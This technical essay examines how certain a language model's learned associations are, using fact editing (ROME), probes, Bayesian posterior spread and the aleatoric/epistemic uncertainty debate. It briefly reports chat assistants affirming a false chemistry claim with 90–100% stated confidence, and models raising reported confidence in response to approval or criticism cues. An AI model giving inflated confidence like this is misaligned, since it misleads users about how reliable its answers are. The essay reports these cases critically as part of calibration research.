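# Measuring how certain a language model's learned associations are

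## Learned associations and the two kinds of uncertainty

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. After "The Eiffel Tower is in", a competent model puts most of the probability on "Paris". The prompt doesn't mention Paris, so the link from tower to city must come from the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterwards. Such a learned link is called an association. Researchers know a fair amount about where associations sit in a network and how to overwrite them, but much less about how certain an association is, and even defining that certainty takes some work.

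The probability a model assigns to "Paris" describes the next word under one set of weights, so it does not measure how certain the learned association is. The same probability could result from thousands of independent documents or from one garbled page copied many times, and a second training run on the same text might not produce the same association.

### How a network holds a fact

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, a layer adds something to each token's vector and leaves the rest in place. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the vector of token $i$ after layer $l$ as

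$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here $a$ is the contribution of attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and $m$ is the contribution of the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a two-step network that works on each token separately. The residual stream is the running sum, and a hidden state, or representation, is the value of that sum at a given layer and token.

After the last layer, an "unembedding" matrix converts the final token's hidden state into one score per vocabulary item, and a further step turns the scores into probabilities. Each item has a single row in that matrix. He, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sparse Readout Prism* that this hides differences in context, since the word "bug" gets its score from the same row in a sentence about insects and in one about software. The row for "Paris" is also the same for every prompt, so anything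 specific to the Eiffel Tower must already be in the hidden state.

Much of it seems to get there through the MLPs. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, observed that an MLP has almost the same form as a lookup table:

$$FF(x) = f(xK^\top)V$$

Each row of $K$ is a key, and the matching row of $V$ is its value. The closer the incoming vector $x$ is to a key, the more of that key's value the layer adds to the residual stream. In the idealised version of the running example, the hidden state at "Tower" matches a key for the monument, and its value pushes the output towards "Paris".

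Geva and colleagues checked this on a 16-layer model. They drew 160 keys at random, retrieved the training passages that activated each key most, and had graduate students look for patterns in the top 25. The students found at least one pattern for every key. But in the lower ten layers, a value's top token almost never matched the word that followed its key's top passage. In the upper layers, agreement rose to 3.5%, which is still low but far above the 0.0004% expected by chance. The cells also do not hold one fact each. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 cells, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top token was not the top token of any single cell.

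Meng and colleagues therefore treated the whole pattern of activations inside the MLP as the key $k$, and the MLP's second weight matrix $W$ as a store that maps many keys to many values at once. On this view it should be possible to write a fact into the weights directly. To move Seattle's Space Needle to Paris, they averaged the key at the last token of the name over a set of short random prefixes, searched for a value vector $v_*$ that made the network output "Paris", and changed the matrix by

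$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda (C^{-1}k_*)^\top$$

where $C$ records how keys usually vary together and $\Lambda$ is proportional to the gap between $v_*$ and what the old matrix returned. They chose where to edit by causal tracing, which tests how far restoring one hidden state brings back an answer that noise has destroyed. On a test set of 10,000 records, GPT-2 XL gave the target answer 22.2% of the time before editing and 99.8% after it.

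A successful edit proves that a layer can hold the fact, but not that the fact was stored only there. Other work suggests that facts are more spread out. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) reports that MLPs in the lower layers add many attributes to the subject's representation. Attention in later layers then extracts the attribute the prompt asks for, often using subject-attribute mappings in its own weights. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) uses the Eiffel Tower as its running example and edits the city from Paris to Rome. After the edit, several distinct internal features in layers 18, 20 and 25 drop out of the computation. The contexts that activate these features most strongly include the Louvre and the Grand Palais.

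Some purpose-built networks do store facts in a clean lookup table. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) describes a one-layer transformer built around a frozen MLP that holds an artificial set of facts. Replacing that MLP with one that held different facts changed the transformer's answers to match. However, the design removed the residual connections and fixed parts of the attention layer, among other changes. Ordinary language models have residual connections and train the whole attention layer, so we can't assume that an association in GPT-J can be removed as a single unit.

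An association is a standing property of the weights, whereas a representation exists only while the network processes some text. Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, compares associations to dispositional beliefs, which a person holds even while asleep, and representations to occurrent beliefs, which are on her mind at the moment. He adds that the stored links can be wrong. A network might link the tower to Rome just as firmly.

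### The instruments

A feature is a property of the input that researchers think the network encodes, usually as a direction in activation space. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set a stricter standard. Activity along the direction must both predict the concept and causally affect it. They warn that a direction that meets this standard may be only one of several that encode the same concept.

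A probe is a small model, usually linear, trained to predict a property from a network's activations, such as whether a hidden state represents a French or an Italian landmark. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. A probe can also score well on a network that has learned nothing. In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the MLP activations of Gemma-2-2B and reached about 0.83 accuracy. They still reached 0.80 when they used the same architecture with random weights.

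A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for features without being told which ones to expect. It rewrites an activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

$$\hat{x} = \mathrm{ReLU}(xW_{enc} + b_{enc})W_{dec} + b_{dec}$$

The inner part determines which dictionary entries are active and how strongly, and $W_{dec}$ contains their directions. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and few active entries. Researchers disagree about whether SAEs improve on the features a network already has. Ye and colleagues found that the MLP's own keys and values scored in a similar range to SAEs on a standard set of interpretability tests.

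Unlike these observational tools, a causal intervention changes something inside the network, such as a hidden state or a weight, and measures the effect on the output. If erasing a supposed "Paris" direction does not change the answer, that direction was probably not carrying the association, although another pathway may have produced the answer instead.

### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

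Statisticians have long distinguished two kinds of uncertainty. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates them with two questions: whether a coin will land heads or tails, and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person may give even odds on both. The uncertainty about the coin is aleatoric because it comes from randomness in the process, and more observations of the same kind will not remove it. The uncertainty about the word is epistemic because it comes from missing knowledge, and looking the word up would remove it.

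Suppose someone new to a town wants to know how often the morning bus is late. She starts with a prior in which every rate from 0 to 100% is equally plausible. After the bus is late on seven of the first ten mornings, she updates to a posterior, a distribution over rates given what she has seen. Its average is 67%, with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points. After a thousand mornings, with the bus late on 700 of them, the average is 70% and the standard deviation is 1.4 points. Her epistemic uncertainty about the rate has nearly gone, but she still can't predict whether tomorrow's bus will be late any better than before.

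An ensemble also estimates the uncertainty that comes from limited data, by comparing several learners. If several newcomers start with different guesses about how often a bus is late and study the same log of its arrivals, their estimates will differ noticeably after ten mornings and nearly coincide after a thousand. The spread among their estimates therefore roughly measures the uncertainty that remains after studying the log. Calibration is a separate property, which a forecaster has if the bus is late on about 70% of the mornings when she puts the chance at 70%.

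The two kinds of uncertainty are easy to confuse in a language model. "The Eiffel Tower is in" can continue with "Paris", but also with "France" or "the". This variety in ordinary writing lowers the probability of "Paris" regardless of how strongly the model associates the tower with the city.

The division between the two kinds of uncertainty is less clean than the textbook version suggests. According to *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025), the division is unambiguous only within a chosen model of the situation, since a coin toss is not random to an observer who knows its full physical state. Describing epistemic uncertainty as "reducible" can also mislead. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) constructs a case in which no amount of data from the usual source reduces the uncertainty, but a single observation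 of another type removes it. Something similar could happen with web text. If every page about a minor monument copies one mistaken source, more pages would not help, but visiting the monument would.

Even the size of epistemic uncertainty depends on the definition. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, considers a learner with two hypotheses left. In the bus example, these would be that the bus is always late and that it is never late. The learner's epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if measured by how much the hypotheses disagree, but close to zero if measured by how many remain. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that researchers use the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for more concepts than two terms can distinguish. The terms are still useful for association strength, provided that researchers state what each method varies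 and what it holds fixed.

### Why training leaves one answer and no spread

For a neural network, the counterpart of the bus's lateness rate is the whole set of weights, $\theta$. Bayes' theorem gives the weight posterior after training data $D$:

$$p(\theta \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)}{p(D)}$$

The posterior distribution starts from the prior $p(\theta)$ and shifts probability toward weights that predict the data well. If we had this distribution, we could measure how strongly each plausible set of weights associates the Eiffel Tower with Paris, and how much that strength varies between them.

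Ordinary training starts from random weights, adjusts them step by step to reduce the prediction error, and saves the result. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe such a result as an estimate of the best available predictor, whose quality depends on the amount and quality of the data. The saved file holds the estimate without an error bar. Computing the exact posterior would mean adding up $p(D \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)$ over every possible setting of billions of weights, which is infeasible. Papamarkou, Skoularidou and colleagues (2024) argue for Bayesian methods in deep learning in *Position*, and name scale as the main obstacle to wider use of these methods. The best-known substitute is an ensemble of networks, each trained from a different random start, but for large language models this multiplies an already enormous training cost.

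A model's own statement of confidence is a poor replacement for a measurement of its uncertainty. In January 2024, Papamarkou and colleagues asked two chat assistants whether the chemical formula for sulfuric acid stood for osmium tetroxide. Both said it did, Bing Chat with 100% confidence and Llama-2-70B with 90%. Calibration is usually judged over many answers, because even a calibrated model gets about one in ten of its 90% answers wrong. Bing Chat's single error is enough to show miscalibration, though, since a calibrated model is never wrong when it reports 100% confidence.

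### The question put to open models

*Exploring the Uncertainty of Learned Associations in LLMs*, a master's project offered by the University of Twente in February 2024, poses the question "How certain are LLMs about their learned associations?" The assignment cites several earlier approaches, including work by Meng and colleagues on locating facts and a study that judged confidence by the consistency of a model's answers, but it calls progress on the uncertainty of the learned representations themselves "sparse". The student was to work on open models such as GPT-J and OpenLLaMA and adapt existing methods such as BayesCap, an uncertainty module for frozen networks from computer vision.

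The assignment's wording shifts from "learned associations" to "uncertainty in the representations", which are different targets. A method might measure precisely how noisy the hidden state at "Tower" is on one prompt without determining how firmly the training data fixed the link to Paris.

The developer of an open-weights model publishes the final weights and enough code to run them. A researcher can then record every hidden state, compute gradients, intervene on activations, and edit or fine-tune the network. Commercial chat interfaces allow little of this. Many open-weights releases omit the training data, the intermediate checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) and the optimizer state (the running averages of past gradients that training software keeps for each weight).

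Missing training data is the most serious gap, because the posterior is defined relative to $D$. Without the data, a researcher has to substitute other text, as Meng and colleagues did when they estimated $C$ from a sample of Wikipedia. With the data, researchers can ask more direct questions. Geva and colleagues had to run through every sentence of the training set to find what activates a key. In *Causal Understanding by LLMs*, Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci tested whether earlier exposure to a sentence made a difference. They compared models on more than 18,000 biomedical sentences, half from the Pile, the public corpus used to train GPT-J and the Pythia models, and half from after 2024.

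Checkpoints and optimizer state have narrower uses. Papamarkou and colleagues describe the Laplace approximation, which fits a bell-shaped distribution around the finished weights and needs no record of how training reached them. They also describe SWAG, which builds its distribution from the path the weights took during training, so a researcher with only the final checkpoint would have to train further to use it. The optimizer state can supply a rough curvature estimate for each weight without extra computation, and it lets someone continue a run under nearly the original conditions. Retraining from new random seeds requires the most, since it needs the data, the full recipe, and the money for another run.

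## What it could mean for an association to be uncertain

A researcher who says that GPT-J is uncertain about where the Eiffel Tower stands could mean four things. To compare them, we need the association strength $a(\theta)$, a number computed from a network with weights $\theta$ to capture how strongly it links the tower to Paris. One simple choice is the network's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome", averaged over many ways of asking for the city.

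She might mean that the training data do not determine $a(\theta)$, so it varies widely under the weight posterior. The width of the distribution of $a(\theta)$ is the posterior spread of the association.

She might mean that the input is ambiguous. "The capital of Georgia is" can continue with Tbilisi or Atlanta. A network may have learned both links from thousands of pages, and its representation at "Georgia" should still leave both readings open. More training text about either place would not resolve the ambiguity, but adding "the country of" to the prompt would. A transformer computes exactly one vector per layer and token, so it is not obvious how it can represent both readings. The vector's position might encode a range of options. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports something like this. Hidden states at layer 14 lay along curved surfaces, and their position depended on the average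 and spread that the model had inferred from data in its prompt.

A third possibility is that the network encodes its confidence internally, for instance as a direction in activation space that separates landmarks it can locate from those it can't. *U-Space* (2026) lists several probes that estimate reliability from hidden states this way. Such a signal can be strong even when the model's answer is wrong.

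Finally, the researcher's measurement might be imprecise. In causal tracing, Meng and colleagues hid the subject with noise three times as large as the natural variation in token vectors, using ten draws per prompt. When they cut the noise to a third, the effects became so small that they could hardly tell which hidden states mattered. The weights had not changed, so the difference was measurement error. Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem if two training runs on the same network produce different dictionaries.

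One recent proposal is close to these meanings but matches none of them. In *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness*, Komanduri, Afshar and colleagues (2026) measure how small an internal push can change a model's answer. They find the token that the last ten layers most often favour, then push the hidden states towards or away from it in growing steps until the answer changes. Across three open models and five question sets, correct answers took larger pushes to change on average than wrong ones, but the separation was modest. Depending on the model and the questions, a randomly chosen wrong answer took a smaller push to change than a randomly chosen correct one between 56% and 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

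Their measure uses a single set of weights, so it can't reveal posterior spread. It makes more sense as a candidate for $a(\theta)$, which someone could compare across networks. In a further experiment that fits this reading, Komanduri and colleagues trained models on text about particular entities, and the answers that had become correct were also harder to dislodge. Presumably repeating one page often enough could have the same effect, although it would add very little evidence.

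### Posterior spread and output-level confidence

A coin shows most clearly how posterior spread differs from output-level confidence. Suppose the training text reports 10,000 flips of one coin, 5,000 heads and 5,000 tails, and let the association strength be the probability of heads. If every probability from 0 to 1 is equally plausible beforehand, then after $h$ heads and $t$ tails the posterior is a Beta distribution:

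$$p(\text{heads}) \sim \mathrm{Beta}(h+1,\; t+1), \qquad \text{mean} = \frac{h+1}{h+t+2}$$

For this coin, the posterior is Beta(5001, 5001), with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.005, so the data determine the link almost exactly. But the entropy of the output is 1 bit, the maximum for two outcomes, because the odds are even. It would be 0 bits if one outcome were certain. A researcher who looked only at the output would therefore rate the link as maximally uncertain.

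Suppose the text mentions a second coin just once, and it landed heads. The posterior is Beta(2, 1), with a mean of 0.67 and a standard deviation of about 0.24, nearly fifty times that of the first coin. Yet the second coin's output entropy is 0.92 bits, slightly lower than the first coin's, so output entropy wrongly ranks the second coin as the less uncertain one.

A trained network can make the mismatch much worse, because ordinary training adjusts the weights to make the training text as probable as possible instead of averaging over a posterior. If the text is a single report of heads, its probability is the probability the network gives to heads, so training pushes that number toward 1. A large network trained on this sentence many times may give heads a probability of 0.999. With the uniform prior, the posterior mean would reach 0.999 only after 998 heads in a row.

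| Evidence in the training text | Probability of heads | Output entropy (bits) | Posterior standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 heads and 5,000 tails | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.005 |
| 1 head, averaged over the posterior | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.24 |
| 1 head, memorised by a network | 0.999 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| 998 heads, no tails | 0.999 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

The last two rows have the same output but very different evidence behind it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman repeat a similar example about a weather forecaster, who can be very sure that the chance of rain is 50% on one day, while her best estimate of 20% for another day may be based on hardly any data.

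Low output probability isn't a reliable sign that an association is uncertain either. Meng and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts that GPT-2 XL continued by naming the right answer before any other capitalised word. On these prompts, the model gave the correct next token an average probability of only 27.0%. Other acceptable continuations probably received some of the rest.

### A memory with error bars

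Each coin has its own number, whereas a network stores many associations in the same weights, so evidence about one can affect another. The simplest model with this property is the linear associative memory. It maps a key vector $k$, which stands for the subject, to a value vector $v$:

$$v = Wk + \varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is random noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in each coordinate. Let the columns of $K$ be the keys that occurred in training, one column per exposure. Each row $w$ of the matrix $W$ predicts one coordinate of the values, so we can treat the rows separately. Let $y$ be the list of training values for that coordinate. We give every weight a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2/\lambda$, so a larger $\lambda$ means a stronger belief that the weights are small.

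Bayes' theorem multiplies the likelihood by the prior, which means that their logarithms add:

$$-\log p(w \mid K, y) = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\left(\lVert y - wK \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2\right) + \text{constant}$$

This is quadratic in $w$, so the posterior is Gaussian. Its covariance is the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives, which is $(KK^\top + \lambda I)/\sigma^2$. The recalled value $wk$ is a weighted sum of uncertain weights, and its variance follows directly:

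$$\mathrm{Var}(wk) = \sigma^2\, k^\top (KK^\top + \lambda I)^{-1} k$$

Statisticians call this model Bayesian linear regression. For example, if $\lambda = 1$ and the training keys all have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, each exposure to a key adds 1 to $KK^\top$ along that key's direction, so after $n$ exposures the variance is $\sigma^2/(n+1)$. It starts at $\sigma^2$, falls to $0.5\sigma^2$ after one exposure, and is about $0.01\sigma^2$ after 100.

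A subject that never occurred in training can still have some support. Take a new key whose cosine with a familiar key is 0.8, where the familiar key has had 100 exposures. The new key has a component of 0.8 along the familiar direction and a component of 0.6 along a direction that no training key touched. The variance is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{0.8^2}{101} + \frac{0.6^2}{1}\right) \approx 0.37\,\sigma^2$$

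This variance is lower than it would be after one direct exposure. The learned location of a little-known tower would therefore look fairly well supported if the tower's key resembled the Eiffel Tower's, even if the resemblance had nothing to do with location.

The variance formula does not include the training values. The variance is therefore the same whether a hundred pages all list Paris or are split evenly between Paris and Rome, unless the researcher estimates $\sigma^2$ from the disagreement.

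### What the editing formula already computes

Researchers already compute something very similar when they edit facts. Meng and colleagues call their editing method Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). It adds $\Lambda (C^{-1}k_*)^\top$ to the weight matrix, where

$$\Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}, \qquad C = KK^\top$$

The denominator of $\Lambda$ is the posterior variance from the linear memory with $\lambda = 0$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$. It also determines how hard it is to overwrite a fact. Among all matrices that return the new value $v_*$ for the key $k_*$, ROME picks the one that adds the least squared error on the old keys, and the added error works out to

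$$\frac{\lVert v_* - Wk_* \rVert^2}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}$$

With perpendicular keys of length 1, overwriting a fact with 100 exposures costs 100 times as much as overwriting a fact with one.

Later work on editing, such as *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), still treats a layer's weights as the ones that minimise squared recall error. MEMIT, a successor to ROME that writes many facts at once across several layers, uses an average of $kk^\top$ over ordinary text, multiplied by a constant. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) explains that this constant sets how strongly the old associations are retained relative to the new ones. In the linear memory, it acts as the number of past exposures, but the researcher chooses it rather than counting exposures. ROME needs no such choice, since multiplying $C$ by any constant leaves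 its update unchanged. The posterior variance does change with the scale of $C$, so ROME's estimate of $C$ could at best rank subjects by how much support they have, without giving the size of the uncertainty.

The derivation doesn't justify treating $k^\top C^{-1}k$ as the uncertainty of GPT-J's facts about landmarks, though the quantity is easy to compute for each one. The derivation assumes that $W$ is the least-squares solution for the old keys and values, but the MLP weights of real language models aren't fitted that way. Gradient descent adjusted all the layers together to predict the next token, without a list of target values, and the keys changed as the lower layers changed. The estimate of $C$ also came from Wikipedia and not from the model's own training text.

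Even if the weights had come from least squares, $k^\top C^{-1}k$ would be closer to a measure of how well the data cover the subject than of how well they support one association with it. ROME reads the key at the last token of the subject's name, where it represents the tower and not the question of which city the tower is in. A thousand sentences about the tower's height would make its key as familiar as a thousand sentences about its location. ROME's success at changing facts doesn't test the formula as a measure of uncertainty, and this use of it remains a proposal.

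### Quantities that survive relabelling

The posterior spread of most numbers inside a network is not meaningful, because many different settings of the weights compute exactly the same function. Swapping two of an MLP's keys along with their values does not change the output, so a layer with 4,096 key-value pairs, as in Geva and colleagues' model, has $4096!$ equivalent orderings. These all fit the data equally well, and under the usual priors they are equally probable. The posterior for any one pair's weights is therefore very wide, but this width does not measure how uncertain the model's associations about the Eiffel Tower are.

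Doubling a key and halving its value also leaves the output unchanged if the MLP uses ReLU. So does rotating the vectors that pass between layers, as long as every matrix that reads or writes them rotates to match and the normalisation steps treat all directions alike. The "Paris" directions in two networks may therefore be unrelated even if both networks have learned the fact equally well.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* describes a study by Rügamer of networks with more weights than they need. In these networks, uncertainty about the weights persists even though the data completely determine the function. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* makes the related point that entropy over the weights may not reflect how much predictive uncertainty more data would remove.

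For this reason, $a(\theta)$ should be a quantity that relabelling does not change. The score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome" qualifies. So does the drop in that difference after a researcher erases a component, if she identifies the component separately in each network by what it does. A claim about "cell 2,113 in layer 17" does not qualify. The quantity $k^\top C^{-1}k$ meets an even stricter requirement, because it stays the same under any invertible linear change of the key coordinates. Once the prior adds $\lambda I$ to $C$, though, it stays the same only under rotations, so the result depends on the coordinates used to specify the prior. Gaussian approximations to the posterior have a similar flaw, which Papamarkou and colleagues call arguably their most fundamental one.

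### Priors and wrong models

The prior has the most influence on rare facts, whose uncertainty also matters most. In the linear memory, raising $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 10 lowers the variance after one exposure from $0.91\sigma^2$ to $0.09\sigma^2$, but after 100 exposures only from $0.0100\sigma^2$ to $0.0091\sigma^2$. Papamarkou and colleagues name choosing the prior and computing the posterior as the two main difficulties of Bayesian deep learning. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, corresponds roughly to a Gaussian prior, but engineers set its strength to make training work well, not to express a belief about how facts behave.

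A uniform prior may be a poor choice for facts, because a tower's location doesn't vary the way coin flips do. Suppose we instead give probability one half to a coin that always lands heads and one half to a coin that never does. After a single head, we know the coin always lands heads, and the standard deviation drops from 0.5 to 0. Under this prior, the network that reached 0.999 after one sentence is not overconfident. A sensible prior for web text lies between this prior and the uniform one, because the tower has one location but pages about it contain mistakes.

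The model of the data can be wrong too. The linear memory treats every exposure as independent evidence. If 100 websites copy one page about a minor monument, the formula gives a variance of about $0.01\sigma^2$, but an analyst who knew about the copying would count one exposure and get $0.5\sigma^2$. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) mentions wrong models as a further source of epistemic uncertainty, and notes that researchers often leave it out because it is hard to treat formally. Deduplicating the training text would help with exact copies but not with paraphrases.

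### Whether a trained network has a posterior at all

A more basic objection to posterior spread is that a released model has only one setting of the weights, so any uncertainty about $a(\theta)$ would seem to belong to us and not to the network. Once we have the weights, we can compute $a(\theta)$ exactly, and then even our uncertainty disappears. The technical literature partly supports this view. *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) assigns zero epistemic uncertainty to a single probabilistic predictor because such a predictor gives one exact distribution. Hüllermeier and Waegeman likewise attribute uncertainty to an agent's state of knowledge.

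I think posterior spread is still meaningful, even though the objection is right about the file. An opinion poll that puts a candidate at 52% also produces one fixed number with no uncertainty in it. Its margin of error describes how much the result could have differed if the pollsters had reached different people. We can likewise ask how much the link from tower to city could have differed given the training data and method. The answer is a fact about how the network got its weights, and anyone deciding whether to rely on the link has good reason to want it.

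*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* supplies a definition that does not need a posterior. Let $h[p_n]$ be the uncertainty of the predictions after $n$ training examples. The expected reduction from $m$ further examples is

$$h[p_n] - \mathbb{E}\big[h[p_{n+m}]\big]$$

where the average runs over the data that a stated source might supply. This works for any procedure that turns data into predictions, including ordinary neural network training, and it treats the random seed as part of the data. The definition concerns predictions. Applying the same idea to associations would mean choosing $a(\theta)$, a training procedure and a source of text, and then asking how much $a(\theta)$ would vary or settle down as the text changed. This adaptation is only a proposal.

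A drawback of this reply is that the result now depends on the training procedure. Suppose we train the linear memory many times by gradient descent on the same data, without a prior, from random starting weights with variance $\alpha^2$. Every run reaches the same answer for every key that occurred in training, so the variance across runs is zero after either one exposure or 100, whereas the posterior variances were $0.5\sigma^2$ and $0.01\sigma^2$. For the new key with a cosine of 0.8, each run keeps its random starting weights along the direction that training didn't change. This gives a variance of $0.36\alpha^2$, which an engineer can make as large or small as she likes by choosing $\alpha$.

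*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* proves a general version of this result for networks that fit their training data exactly. It also proves that in a different setting, where training completely determines the predictor, disagreement between networks shrinks to zero even though real uncertainty remains. Varying the data as well as the seed captures part of the uncertainty that this disagreement misses. If each run of the linear memory also gets freshly drawn noisy values, the variance is $\sigma^2$ after one exposure and $0.01\sigma^2$ after 100, so the rare link is again less certain.

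### The dispute over epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Posterior spread is a kind of epistemic uncertainty, and researchers disagree about whether that category is well defined. The usual mathematical version starts from the entropy $H(Y)$ of a prediction $Y$ after averaging over the posterior:

$$H(Y) = H(Y \mid \Theta) + I(Y; \Theta)$$

The term $H(Y \mid \Theta)$ is the entropy that would remain on average if we knew the right parameters. The mutual information $I(Y;\Theta)$ measures how much predictions differ across plausible parameter settings. Researchers interpret the first as aleatoric uncertainty and the second as epistemic uncertainty.

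The equation is correct, but Wimmer and colleagues argue that its terms do not properly measure aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. A uniform belief over a coin's probability of heads, before any flips, represents complete ignorance, so one would expect all the uncertainty to be epistemic. The formula instead assigns 0.72 bits to the aleatoric part and only 0.28 to the epistemic part. After a single head, the aleatoric part is still 0.72 and the epistemic part is about 0.20. The epistemic part reaches its maximum, here 1 bit, when someone knows that the coin always lands the same way but not which way, as with the bus that is either always late or never late. They conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses, not ignorance.

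They also object to adding the two parts together. If total and epistemic uncertainty both start at their maximum on the same scale, the aleatoric part must start at zero, even when the process is random. In their experiments with image classifiers and small tabular problems, the aleatoric estimate fell in three of four cases as the training sets grew, although the data had not become less noisy. When they made the data noisier, the epistemic estimates mostly stayed flat and very low, even as accuracy fell sharply.

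*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* argues that two words have to cover too many concepts. "Aleatoric", for example, can refer to randomness in the training data, randomness in the test data, the average entropy above, or the entropy that would remain after infinite data. On this view, mutual information is only an estimate of how much uncertainty further data would remove, and simulations with very simple models showed that the estimate can be far off. Even so, choosing new training examples by mutual information worked better in the paper's experiments than choosing them by total entropy, possibly because mutual information tracks what the next few examples will show about the parameters.

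Other critics would drop or blur the division. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, argue that popular definitions of the two terms directly contradict each other, and they propose a spectrum of uncertainties instead. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) makes the milder claim that analysts set the boundary when they choose how finely to model a situation.

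The division also has defenders. Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, cite Sale and colleagues, who attribute the problems to current mathematical tools rather than to the division itself. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives a practical reason to keep it. An assistant should ask what the user meant when a request is ambiguous, but look up a fact it lacks or defer to someone else. Whichever formula turns out to be right, the assistant should ask for clarification on the Georgia prompt, and look up a badly supported link or defer to someone else.

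Alamri and colleagues try to explain why there are so many formulas. They draw outcomes from a model's own predictions and penalise the unrealistic ones. The average penalty splits into a spread between plausible models, a spread within each model's predictions, and a bias, which is how far the models' combined prediction lies from the truth. A logarithmic penalty yields the entropy formula above, and a squared penalty yields variances. If they are right, two measures can give different results without either being wrong, because they measure different kinds of error.

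This suggests using variance for association strength, because $a(\theta)$ is a single number and we want to know how far off it might be. Variance avoids one of the oddities that Wimmer and colleagues found. They compared a belief spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.7 with one spread evenly between 0.45 and 0.85. The two are equally wide, and both have a standard deviation of 0.115, but mutual information gives 0.04 for one and 0.08 for the other. Variance still has the other oddity, because it rates the coin that always lands the same way as more uncertain than the coin nobody knows anything about. This seems acceptable to me for association strength, because a guess halfway between "always" and "never" is certain to be badly wrong.

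Variance does not measure bias, which nobody can compute without knowing the truth. An association can therefore have a very small posterior variance and still be false.

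## What hidden states say about confidence in an answer

Internally encoded confidence is the easiest of the four meanings to test on a released model, because the test needs only the published weights and some questions with known answers. A researcher records the hidden states while the model answers, then looks for a pattern that separates right answers from wrong ones. Several studies have found such patterns, but it is much less clear that the patterns measure how well the training data support a particular association.

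### Scores taken from the output

A hidden-state method has to outperform confidence scores that don't require access to the network's hidden states. The score that takes the least compute is maximum probability, the probability the model assigns to the answer it picks. Another is verbal confidence, a number the model writes when a user asks for its confidence in the answer. Xiong and colleagues tested verbal confidence in 2023 and found that it is often too high.

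Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning of a model's answers varies when it answers the same question repeatedly. Suppose a researcher samples ten answers to the question of where the Eiffel Tower is, and a second model groups the answers that mean the same thing, so "Paris" and "It stands in Paris" fall into one group. If nine answers mean Paris and one means Rome, and each counts equally, the entropy over the groups is 0.47 bits.

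The repeated sampling is slow. For a model with 31 billion parameters, *U-Space* reports that semantic entropy adds at least 55 seconds of computing time per question, compared with less than a thousandth of a second for reading a hidden state. In 2024, Kossen and colleagues trained probes to predict semantic entropy from hidden states, which avoids the sampling, but semantic entropy is still a property of the output.

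Researchers usually compare confidence scores by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. A useless score has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has 1.

Confidence scores taken from a model's output often disagree with each other. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared verbal confidence with answer probabilities in 30 open models. The average correlation across individual questions was only 0.135, which accounts for about 2% of the variation. Instruction-tuned models tended to report high confidence and give their answers probabilities near 1, which leaves little variation to correlate. Their verbal confidence was also worse calibrated than that of base models, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.287, compared with 0.191. Adding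 cues such as approval or criticism to the prompt raised the reported confidence without bringing it closer to the probabilities. Zhang and colleagues use "internal confidence" to mean answer probabilities or semantic entropy, so both sides of their comparison come from the output.

### Regressing each layer on the one before

*Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?* (Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji, 2025) builds on earlier findings that many layers do little when a model makes up an answer. If so, it should be easier to predict what a layer will do on wrong answers than on right ones. The paper's method, the Bayesian Linear Lens, uses this difference to compute a confidence score.

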